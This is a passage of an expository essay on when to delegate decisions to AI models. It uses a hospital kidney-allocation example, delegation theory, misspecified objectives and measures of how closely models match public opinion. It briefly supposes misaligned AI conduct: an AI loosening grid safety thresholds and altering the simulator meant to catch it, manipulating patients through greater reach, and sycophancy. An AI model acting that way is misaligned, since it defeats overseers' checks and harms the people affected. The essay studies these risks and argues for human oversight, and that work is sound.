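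The voters were imaginary too, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. The experiment still shows how a model's opinions can affect its decision even when it is told to consider only the voter's welfare. It has to decide what is good for Margaret, and it may use the same values that produced its default.

### The newspaper ethicist

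If models gave better moral advice than people, these values might be less worrying. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that some of it came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In an earlier part of the research, 501 US adults preferred moral explanations by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to those of other participants, though the differences were small.

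GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 raters likewise preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to style.

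In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with some of these problems. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's columns so that it would write in his style, and used 20 dilemmas that appeared after the model's release. Their 2023 pilot study also included raters who might notice subtler flaws, with 69 business students and 17 experts (academics and clergy). Raters who scored one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who compared the two directly chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few experts to rule out chance.

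In the main study, 642 people each considered five of the dilemmas. Participants judged the AI's advice more useful in 53.7 per cent of cases when the researchers hid the source, but in only 46.8 per cent when they named it. Since the advice was identical, at least some participants were judging its source as well as its content. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the quality of the advice from how persuasively the model wrote it.

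The psychologist Gary Marcus said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a casual reader might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah, the columnist, had thought about at length. This concern is especially serious for anyone who rejects human opinion as the standard, because the ratings are themselves human opinions. If our moral judgment is unreliable, they cannot show that a model's is better. In 1950, white raters in the South might have given the highest scores to advice that defended segregation gracefully.

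### Recognising better judgment than our own

Suppose a model tells the kidney committee that one of its rules is unjust, and the committee disagrees. Either the model has noticed something the committee missed, or it has made a mistake. Let h be the share of such yes-or-no questions that the committee gets right, and m the share that the model gets right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

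m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)].

Suppose a committee is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and a model's errors are independent of the committee's. When the two disagree, the chance that the model is right is about 83 per cent if it is right on 95 per cent of questions overall, but only 27 per cent if it is right on 60 per cent. The committee should listen to the first model and usually ignore the second, even when both models give the same answer. A bank can measure these accuracy rates for loan defaults, but the committee has no such record for questions of justice. If the committee scores the model by its own opinions, every question on which the model is right and the committee is wrong will count against the model. This is a serious objection to giving a model power on the grounds that its values are supposedly better than ours.

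One reply is that the model can give reasons, and people can often check an answer they could not have found, as with the solution to a crossword clue. The model might point out that the committee's rule gives points for children but none for a disabled brother the patient looks after. The committee can see that this matters without trusting the model.

There is some evidence that models can find such considerations. For a test called MoReBench, philosophers listed what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover. Models' ordinary answers scored poorly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write the lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Across 11 models and another 100 dilemmas, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers'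 lists by more than two to one.

Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models reason about morality much better than the earlier scores suggested. It seems good evidence that models can list relevant considerations, but that ability may not be worth much on its own. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though its ordinary answers scored far lower. The committee mostly needs help weighing the considerations. Zhu and Lazar also cite work in which irrelevant emotional details changed models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. That kind of test is useful because it reveals mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer, although a model could pass by being consistently wrong.

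Reasons can also persuade people of false claims. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers on the 2026 study, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser could convince him its ethical advice was good. The committee could guard against this by having the model argue the opposite case to a second group. If both groups were convinced, their agreement would be stronger evidence that the model writes persuasively than that either position on kidneys was right.

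Checking a model's reasons works best over what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, where people would readily agree after an explanation. He suggests that even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. A model that argued for interracial marriage in 1800 could have given excellent reasons and still failed to persuade people.

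Another reply is to test a model on questions that people once disputed and have since settled. The model would have to learn only from texts written while the questions were still open, because today's models have read how the disputes ended. This would be a fair test for factual questions, though being right about fluoride is weak evidence of being right about kidneys, just as Beth's arithmetic told Ann little about her views on abortion. For moral questions, whoever marked the answers would use present opinion. A model that did well would have predicted how opinion changed, which is impressive but does not prove that opinion changed for the better.

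The most practical reply is to let a model advise before anyone gives it authority. Yudkowsky considers a cautious version of this even for a superintelligence, in which a "Last Judge" would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. He also thinks it should be easier for an extrapolated volition to prevent an action than to order one, because warning people that they will regret something takes less confidence than telling them what to do instead. A hospital could similarly let the model object to the committee's choice and require a quick review by a second group, without letting it choose the patient itself.

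People would then make the final decisions, including some mistaken ones. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and a committee of white Americans in 1800 might well have used one to keep slavery. But until someone can tell a model with better values from one with worse values, a human veto seems less risky. It would still harm patients whom the committee wrongly turns down, so the hospital should at least record every objection the committee overrules and have people outside the committee review them later.

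## How much disagreement is worth accepting for better judgement

A hospital that can overrule a model doesn't have to accept the model's values, but each time it overrules the model, it may lose better judgment. Legislatures have the same problem with government agencies. If members of Congress set every limit on air pollution themselves, the limits will reflect what they want, but most of them know little about chemistry. An agency's scientists know more, but the limits they set will also reflect their own preferences. Political scientists and economists have long studied this trade-off under the name of delegation. *Delegation* (2013), a textbook chapter, covers the standard version, in which a legislature either makes the decision itself or hands it to an agency with more expertise.

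### The ally principle

According to the ally principle, if agents are otherwise alike, you should delegate to the one whose preferences are closest to yours. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) found that the principle holds when agents are fully informed, but not when they lack information or differ in ability, as reported in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010). AI models often lack information and differ a lot in ability, so the principle alone isn't a reason for a hospital to choose the model that agrees with it most.

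Jo shows that the principle can also fail when the agent is an organisation. Suppose Congress wants a pollution limit of 50, and the official who drafts it wants 60. Her boss can change the draft, but this takes effort, so he leaves it alone if it is within 3 points of what he wants. If he also wants 50, she will draft 53 and he will let it stand. If he wants 47, she will draft 50, which is what Congress wants. So Congress does better with the boss who disagrees with it. But this works only because the official anticipates what her boss will accept. If an AI model drafted 60 whatever its reviewer wanted, a reviewer who wanted 50 would change the draft to 50, and Congress would do better with a reviewer who agreed with it.

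In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) found that the principle can also fail for small changes in the agent's bias when the delegator limits the agent's options and the world can be in only a finite number of states.

The evidence from real legislatures is mixed. Jo describes research by Epstein and O'Halloran, who found that the US Congress delegated less when the government was divided between the parties. Volden found no such pattern in a welfare programme that US states ran from 1935 to 1996. Neither result is a direct test of the principle, because researchers had no good measure of what agencies wanted and used party control instead.

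### The basic formula

Suppose a hospital gives each kidney patient a priority score from 0 to 100. For each patient there is a score that the hospital would give if it knew all the facts and thought carefully. In practice it makes errors, which are zero on average and have a typical size, or standard deviation, of H. If the cost of a mistake is the square of its size, so that an error of 20 is four times as bad as an error of 10, then deciding for itself costs the hospital on average

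H².

A model makes errors too, with a typical size of M. It also has a preference gap, g, because it would choose a different score from the hospital even if both knew all the facts. Its total distance from the score the hospital would want is its error e plus the gap, and

(e + g)² = e² + 2eg + g².

The middle term averages zero, because the errors do, as long as they are unrelated to the gap. Delegating therefore costs

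M² + g²,

and the hospital should delegate when this is less than H². The ally principle follows directly, since if two models have the same M, the one with the smaller gap costs less.

The gap may also vary from patient to patient. If it has an average of a and a standard deviation of v, the average of g² is a² + v², so the loss from delegating is M² + a² + v². The table gives some examples.

| Who decides | Typical error | Average gap | Variation in gap | Cost |
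|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| An AI with a steady gap | 6 | 5 | 0 | 36 + 25 = 61 |
| An AI in full agreement | 11 | 0 | 0 | 121 |
| An AI with a varying gap | 6 | 5 | 7 | 36 + 25 + 49 = 110 |
| The same AI, after correcting for the average gap | 6 | 0 | 7 | 36 + 49 = 85 |

The hospital should delegate to the AI with the steady gap of 5 points, not to the one that agrees with it completely but makes more errors. It should reject the AI with the varying gap unless the hospital can subtract the average gap of 5 points from every score.

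The formula also gives the largest steady gap the hospital should accept, √(H² − M²). If the hospital's typical error is 10 points and the model's is 6, the limit is 8 points. The limit would be 10 points if the model never made an error, and zero if it were no more accurate than the hospital.

The hospital should make the same choices if it averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. If the errors and the variation in the gap follow bell curves, the hospital's own scores are off by an average of 8.0 points, and the AI's are off by 6.4, 8.8, 8.4 and 7.4 in the four rows. Bendor and Meirowitz similarly found that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on the delegator's dislike of risk. Many more depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy one chooses. That assumption may be false for a mayor who knows roughly what happens when people stay home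 in a storm, but not what happens when a whole city tries to leave.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. A model that is exactly right for 99 per cent of patients and off by 90 points for the rest has an average squared error of 81, which is better than the hospital's 100. Many hospitals would still refuse to use it, and they could reasonably give very large errors even more weight than squaring does.

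People affected by a decision can rarely make it themselves. Someone applying for benefits, for example, has to accept either an official's decision or a model's. If the official has a typical error of 10 and a steady gap of 12 from what the applicant would choose, her loss is the sum of their squares, 100 + 144 = 244. A model with an error of 6 would be better for her unless its gap exceeded about 14, so she could accept a model that disagreed with her slightly more than the official does.

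### Disagreement that nobody can predict

In the table, 7 points of variation add more to the loss than a steady gap of 5, and subtracting the average gap doesn't reduce the variation. How much of the variation is unpredictable depends on what the hospital knows. Suppose half the patients have children, and the model scores them 12 points higher than the hospital would want and everyone else 2 points lower. The gap then averages 5, with a standard deviation of 7, so the loss from delegating is 110. If the hospital discovers the pattern, it can correct the two groups separately, and the loss falls to 36.

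This is a good reason to investigate a model's values, but not to require that they match ours. It may be safer for a hospital to use a model with strong but known views about children than one whose views are closer to the hospital's on average but change unpredictably.

Corrections also need data. Suppose the hospital estimates the average gap by comparing the model's scores with its own for n patients. If the errors are independent, each difference combines the model's error, the variation in its gap and the hospital's error, so its variance is 36 + 49 + 100 = 185. After the correction, delegating costs about

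85 + 185 / n.

The hospital needs at least 13 patients for this to fall below 100, and with 100 patients it is about 87. If the hospital's own scores are biased, for example against patients who seem rude, the correction will copy the bias.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that classic models of delegation assume the delegator knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides alone, she should open it, which earns her 2 on average. Bob, before deciding, would learn one value that the box does not hold. If he shared her preferences, letting him decide would earn her about 2.33 on average. But Bob values the box's contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal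 probability, and she doesn't know which. Letting him decide now earns her only about 1.92 on average, so she should open the box herself. If she knew that he valued the contents at 4 more, she could cancel the bias by charging him 4 whenever he opened the box, and delegating would be worthwhile. If she knew that he valued them at 3 less, paying him 3 each time he opened it would cost her more than his knowledge is worth, so she should still open the box herself.

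### One task or every task

Herrmann and colleagues also explain why people can sensibly let a model do one job but not every job. Suppose that, even after learning all about a model's beliefs and values, a hospital would prefer policy A to policy B, while the model would prefer B. The hospital would lose by letting the model choose between them. So if the hospital is willing to delegate every decision that might come up, no such pair of policies can exist. Herrmann and colleagues prove a version of this and conclude that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

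Even shared values would not be enough, because the hospital would also have to trust the model's beliefs completely. For example, whenever the hospital learned that the model expected a treatment to add at least five years of life, it would have to expect at least five years itself. These results assume that both sides have consistent preferences and maximise expected utility. Language models often don't, and Herrmann and colleagues think this makes broad delegation even harder.

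If a model does only one kind of task, its accuracy can make up for some disagreement. A disagreement about euthanasia, for example, would matter much more if the model ran the whole hospital than if it only scored scans.

A model may also have options that people lack, which Herrmann and colleagues call greater reach. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can try only three boxes, while Bob can try those and two more that are always profitable. If each faces a random one of the boxes they can try, Alice earns about 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.9. Alice would still be better off delegating to Bob if he kept up to about 1.2 each time. Greater reach can be harmful, since a model's extra options might include manipulating patients into accepting its decisions.

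### Advice or delegation

Economists have found that when an adviser, such as a model, has its own aims, asking for its advice and keeping the decision can be worse than delegating. Suppose the right scores for patients are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an expert knows each one exactly but always wants the hospital to use a score 5 points higher. If the hospital took her advice literally, she would say 65 when the right score was 60. Once the hospital learned to subtract 5, she would say 70, so the hospital couldn't trust her exact numbers for long.

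Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that an expert like this can credibly communicate only broad ranges. Here she can tell the hospital at most whether the score is below about 13, between 13 and 47, or above 47. The hospital would then do best to pick the middle of the range. The average cost works out as follows:

| Arrangement | Average cost |
|---|---|
| The hospital decides with no information about the patient | 833 |
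| The expert advises and the hospital decides | 159 |
| The expert decides | 25 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that a decision-maker should prefer delegating to taking advice unless the conflict is too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe the trade-off as losing information by taking advice or losing control by delegating. In this example, the expert's advice becomes useless once her gap reaches 25 points, but the hospital should still let her decide until the gap reaches about 29. Beyond that, it should decide alone.

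Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is some reason not to give a hospital committee a veto over a model's proposals. But the committee may be unable to rule out an extreme conflict, and the result assumes an expert who adjusts her proposals to get what she wants. If a model reports what it knows without trying to influence the decision, the committee can do much better by taking its advice than by delegating the decision to it.

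Suppose an honest model estimates the score that the hospital's own values would support, still with a typical error of 6. Using its estimate costs 36, compared with 61 when the model decides by its own values. If its errors are independent of the hospital's, the hospital can do even better by giving the model's estimate about three quarters of the weight and its own estimate the rest:

(100 × 36) / (100 + 36) ≈ 26.

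The hospital has to choose the weights well and have time to consider every patient, which may be hard with 300 files to process in an afternoon. A sycophantic model's advice would lean towards what the hospital already believed, so its errors would no longer be independent of the hospital's and averaging would help much less.

Who makes the decision may also affect what an expert chooses to learn. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, considers an expert who can investigate what is best for herself, what is best for the decision-maker, or some mixture. If she will make the decision, she investigates what is best for herself. If she can only advise, the decision-maker will discount advice based on such information, so she has a reason to look for information useful to both. A model that looks up its own evidence might behave similarly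 if its training gave it aims of its own, though the article is about people.

### When greater skill makes things worse

The formula holds the gap fixed, so making a model more accurate always helps. But a model that pursues a goal over many steps can widen the gap as it gets better at reaching it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they tell the algorithm to maximise only revenue and engagement. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100.

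Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, so the total is 16. As the algorithm raises revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. But because the algorithm optimizes only revenue and engagement, it continues until they are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of about 14.1. A less effective algorithm would have been better for the designers, because the total would have been higher if the process had stopped sooner.

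Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can have no limit under these assumptions:

- People care about several features of the world, and more of each is better.
- The features compete for limited resources, so eventually one can increase only if another decreases.
- The AI's objective rewards only some of the features, and nothing protects the rest.
- The objective never changes, and the AI keeps pushing it towards the highest value it can reach.
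- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, the possible states that are at least as good as any given level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
- At least one of the omitted features can get far enough worse.

To see why, choose any level of well-being, however low. Among the possible states of the world that are at least that good, one scores highest on the AI's objective. If a feature omitted from the objective can still get worse in that state, the AI can sacrifice a little of it and use the resources to increase a feature that the objective rewards. The resulting state scores higher than any state that meets the chosen level, so an AI that keeps pursuing the highest score must eventually bring well-being below that level.

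Diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy the compactness assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the benefit from spending more resources on each feature falls towards zero, the features' benefits add together, as do their costs, and no feature ever becomes almost free to increase.

The last assumption matters most for ordinary decisions. The recommendation site's variety can't fall below zero, so its loss is limited. A model that only scores patients from 0 to 100 can't score any patient wrong by more than 100 points. The theorem is much more worrying for a model that controls a hospital's budget with instructions to shorten waiting lists, since it could keep cutting whatever the instructions leave out.

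Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to have the AI leave the omitted features unchanged. It can then only help, if its objective correctly values the features it includes, but this is hard to arrange when nobody can list what the objective omits. The second is for people to keep updating the objective so that it always rewards the features that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement until too many features matter equally, as long as the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the AI might waste resources, the only guarantee against loss is to switch it off immediately.

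Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider how much designers would have to tell a very capable AI about their preferences to make it safe. They study objectives that judge only outcomes. For example, an AI that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce power cuts might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and change the simulator that is supposed to catch such mistakes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the designers must supply at least

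D / p

bits of information. Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. D measures how much better acceptable performance is than what the AI would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal.

This number depends heavily on the inputs. If p is one in a million, acceptable performance is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal would lead to performance of about 0.001, then D is about 4, so the designers need at least 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is vastly larger. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding AI might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them in case some are unattainable.

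Marklund and colleagues' conclusion seems too pessimistic if the AI can generalise. Their main theorem assumes that the AI can't learn anything about one outcome from how good another is. They extend it to groups of equally good outcomes, but the AI still can't learn about one group from another. Someone who tells a model not to loosen one safety threshold would expect it to draw some conclusions about the others. They leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. They also prove that a suitable objective with very little information about what people want can still improve on the starting point if the AI optimises weakly enough.

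Skill and control may also conflict for a more ordinary reason. *The governor's dilemma*, a work on indirect government, argues that competent agents are hard to control because the people who rely on them need their contributions, and that strict control keeps agents from developing and using their abilities. In the kidney example, reducing the model's error from 6 to 3 lowers the loss by 27 points. But if the hospital has to give up some control to get this improvement, and the steady gap grows from 5 to more than about 7.2, the less accurate model would have been better.

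### From the formula to questions of fact

Each part of the formula, and each assumption behind it, depends on something that people can investigate:

| Part of the formula | Question of fact |
|---|---|
| The current decider's error | How often, and how badly, do the people who decide now get it wrong? |
| The model's error | How accurate is the model on the cases it will decide, and is there a right answer to score it against? |
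| The average gap | Whose preferences should the model serve, and how far are its own from theirs? |
| The variation in the gap | How much does the gap change between cases, and can anyone predict the changes? |
| The correction | Do people notice the gap and allow for it when they use the model? |
| The assumption that the gap stays the same | How far can the model push its objective, and can people change the objective in time? |

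The hospital can directly observe only how far the model's scores are from its own. For the AI with the steady gap of 5, the average squared difference would be 100 + 36 + 25 = 161. The hospital could find the gap by averaging the differences, because the errors cancel out over many patients. But it couldn't tell how much of the other 136 came from its own errors and how much from the model's, because no later event would show which of them had given a patient the right score. The hospital would also have to collect these scores before it knew whether the model was worth using. An opinion survey would be quicker, if a model's answers turn out to predict its decisions.

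## Whose opinions, and how close the models are to them

Even after a hospital has decided whose opinions a model should share, those people will disagree with each other. If the hospital polls them and looks for a model that shares the majority's answer to each question, the majority's answers can contradict each other even if each person's answers are consistent.

### When majorities contradict themselves

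List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give the example of a court with three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
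| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that he is not liable. In another example, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and they can bear the loss. Each of them doubts a different condition, so all three reject the plan, although two of the three accept each condition.

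Other ways of combining votes have the same problem. List and Pettit prove this for any method that gives everyone equal weight, applies the same rule to every question, and settles each question using only people's answers to it. No such method produces a complete and consistent set of answers for every combination of consistent individual views.

The proof for three people is short. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that he is not liable. Because each vote is two to one, the method must accept all three claims or reject all three. Both results are contradictory, because the defendant would either have broken a contract without being liable or be liable when there was no contract to break.

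This affects any survey that compares a model with the public one question at a time. A model with consistent opinions could agree with the majority on at most two of the court's three questions, because the majority's three answers contradict each other.

The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third, which would make the defendant liable, or by voting only on liability, which would let him go free. Whoever chooses the method therefore decides the case. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the problem disappears if people's views line up along a single dimension, meaning that people could stand in a row so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority then always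 agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Opinions about taxes might line up like this, but opinions about kidneys seem less likely to, because they mix medicine, family and fairness.

### Three ways to handle disagreement

Developers could instead stop looking for a single set of opinions. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to reflect a variety of views:

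- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model takes on a particular perspective when someone directs it to, such as that of the user or of a religious community.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers vary as a population's do. If 30 per cent of the population opposes the death penalty, so do 30 per cent of the model's answers.

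Presenting a range of views works well when a person will make the decision. A model that advises a kidney committee can explain why some people would take a patient's children into account and others would not. But a model that chooses the patient has to act on one of these views. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include in the range.

If the model adapts to its user, the hospital has to ask who the user is, because the doctor who types the request is not the patient who may miss out on a kidney. Adapting can also turn into sycophancy. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how several assistants discuss abortion with liberal and conservative users. When the conversation moved on to gun control, Grok's answers matched the view suggested by the user's position on abortion, though the user had not mentioned guns. No other assistant in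 the audit did this.

Mirroring a population would make some decisions random. Suppose 60 per cent of the public would give a kidney to the patient with children, and 40 per cent to the patient who has waited longer. A model that mirrored the public would choose the parent 60 per cent of the time, so two parents in identical situations could get different results. It would also agree with people less often. The chance that its choice matched that of a randomly chosen person would be

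0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent,

compared with 60 per cent for a model that always chose the parent. Some people might still prefer the random model, because the minority would sometimes get its way.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the research, points out that developers who pick one of these approaches still have to say whose judgments define success. These could be the judgments of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A model could mirror Americans as a whole and still misrepresent Americans over 65.

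### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of agreement comes from OpinionQA, a set of questions from US opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used to compare models with the public. It applies to questions whose answers have an order, such as "very", "somewhat", "not much" and "not at all". Suppose one could change people's answers until the share choosing each option was the same as the model's. W is the smallest number of steps per person that this would take, where moving from one option to the next counts as one step. Mathematicians call W the Wasserstein distance. If there are N options, the score for the question is

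1 − W / (N − 1),

and the model's overall score is the average over all the questions. A score of 1 means that the two sets of answers match perfectly.

Suppose 40 per cent of people choose the first of four options, 30 per cent the second, 20 per cent the third and 10 per cent the fourth, while the model's shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. To match the model, 30 in every 100 people would have to move three steps and another 10 would have to move one step. That is 100 steps per 100 people, so W is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The table compares this model with two others.

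| Model's answers (%) | Steps per person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The model that always picks the second option gets 0.73, although 70 per cent of people disagree with it. A model that picked at random from the four options would get 0.83. Scores therefore mean little without knowing what a simple rule would score on the same questions.

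The measure also compares each question separately. Suppose half of a town supports more immigration and half supports the death penalty, and these are mostly different people. A model could match both percentages even if every answer supporting more immigration came with one supporting the death penalty, a combination that hardly anyone in the town holds.

The nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested are now mainly of historical interest. They came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and some had no post-training. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), research from 2024 found that post-training can make a model's answers less varied and less like the public's. Scores also go out of date quickly. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) cites a finding that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo disagreed on 27 per cent of OpinionQA's questions.

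### How close models are to different countries

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used this measure on a much larger scale. They asked eight models 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which has more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions. GPT-5, the newest model, had the highest average score, 0.862. On a four-option question, this would mean moving each person's answer by about 0.4 steps on average.

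The scores differed between countries. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. When the questions were in English, it was closer to Germany (0.854) than to China (0.817). Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggest that models learn more about countries whose languages are common on the internet. This cannot fully explain the scores, since DeepSeek-R1 was surprisingly close to Slovakia and Mongolia.

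They also compared the model's closeness to each country with that of the average of human answers around the world, which is a better test than the raw score. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as the world average was, and closer than the world average to some other developed countries. It was further than the world average from most countries, especially developing ones. Even Chile was in this group, because its answers are very close to the world average.

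After seeing five examples of the format, each model wrote a percentage for every option instead of choosing an answer. These percentages may be predictions of what people would say rather than the model's own views. The study is therefore better evidence of which publics' opinions the models can predict than of which publics' opinions they share.

The study is also good evidence that models can adapt to a country. GPT-5's score for China was 0.835 in English and 0.860 in Chinese. It rose to 0.895 when the researchers told the model, in English, to pretend to be Chinese, and to 0.904 when they did this in Chinese and added five examples of how Chinese people had answered. Across all the models, countries and other methods, changing the language improved the score in over 82 per cent of cases, though it didn't help GPT-5 with Germany, and earlier research on Claude had found that translating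 questions did not help.

### Political and moral opinions

When models do give their own political views, most of them lean left by American standards. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scores eight models on 20 role-play scenarios, from −100 for the most conservative answers to +100 for the most liberal. Seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much that this was not significantly different from zero. The average voter may not score zero on this scale, so the scores are better evidence of which way the models lean than of how far they are from the public.

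More recent models seem to agree with each other closely about US presidents. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 on two settings, Gemini Flash 3.6 and Mistral's chatbot twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. They scored the long-term effect on the United States of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5. The average scores were:

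| Administration | Average score |
|---|---|
| Obama | +2.65 |
| Biden | +2.04 |
| Trump, first term | −0.67 |
| Trump, second term | −2.95 |

All five configurations put the administrations in this order. When two configurations judged the same action on the same day, one called it beneficial and the other harmful in only about 4 per cent of cases. The models disagreed more about a few actions, such as the expansion of parole and asylum admissions, which they scored positively 54 per cent of the time and negatively 29 per cent.

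The scores could partly reflect the choice of actions, which Claude Opus 5 helped to select, or good evidence about their effects, since the instructions asked for judgments based on evidence rather than politics. Vasilyev also did not survey people. But the polling organisation Pew reports in *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) that 34 per cent of US adults approved of Trump's performance in April 2026, as did 69 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican. Approving of a president is different from judging the long-term effects of what he does. Still, those Republicans are very unlikely to have given his second term an average of −2.95, and they would not have found a model that shared their view among these five.

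Models agree less about some international disputes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that they often took opposite sides. When the countries in a dispute spoke different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. On other subjects, such as the blockade of Qatar, no change to the prompt altered their positions.

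Models can make moral judgments similar to people's for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares how people and five models judged characters who either disclosed something or kept quiet about it. In one comparison, the models' average ratings of moral character in four situations correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But on a six-point scale, the models rated helpful motives 1.13 points higher than people did and competitive motives 1.07 points lower.

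The correlations are less impressive than they sound, because with only four situations, a model can get a high correlation by putting them in roughly the right order, even if all its ratings are too generous. The difference in motives could matter to an employer that used a model to investigate complaints. The model might agree with the employer that an employee was right to report a colleague, but miss that she did it to get his job.

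Another problem is that moral surveys often leave out the questions people disagree about most. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares models with the majority of human judges and drops cases without a usable majority from the relevant score. The paper reasonably treats the majority's answer as a point of comparison and not as moral truth. But we could learn little from a high score on the remaining cases about the choice between the two kidney patients, where there may be no majority to agree with.

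### Imitating the public

A model that disagrees with people might still be able to predict what they want and act on that. Fulay and colleagues tried this with imaginary voters, and the Pew Research Center has since run a similar test with real people. Pew gave a model the characteristics of each person who had answered a survey, and the model answered the same questions on that person's behalf, as their "digital twin" (*Methodology*, 2026).

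In a test with 6,700 people, the percentages from Claude Opus 4.6 were wrong by 11.4 points on average, and those from GPT-5.1 by 13.3 points. The Pew Research Center found that the two models also made different mistakes, as these percentages show:

| Survey answer | Real people | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69 | 70 | 100 |
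| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56 | 25 | 57 |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters only) | 65 | 46 | 88 |

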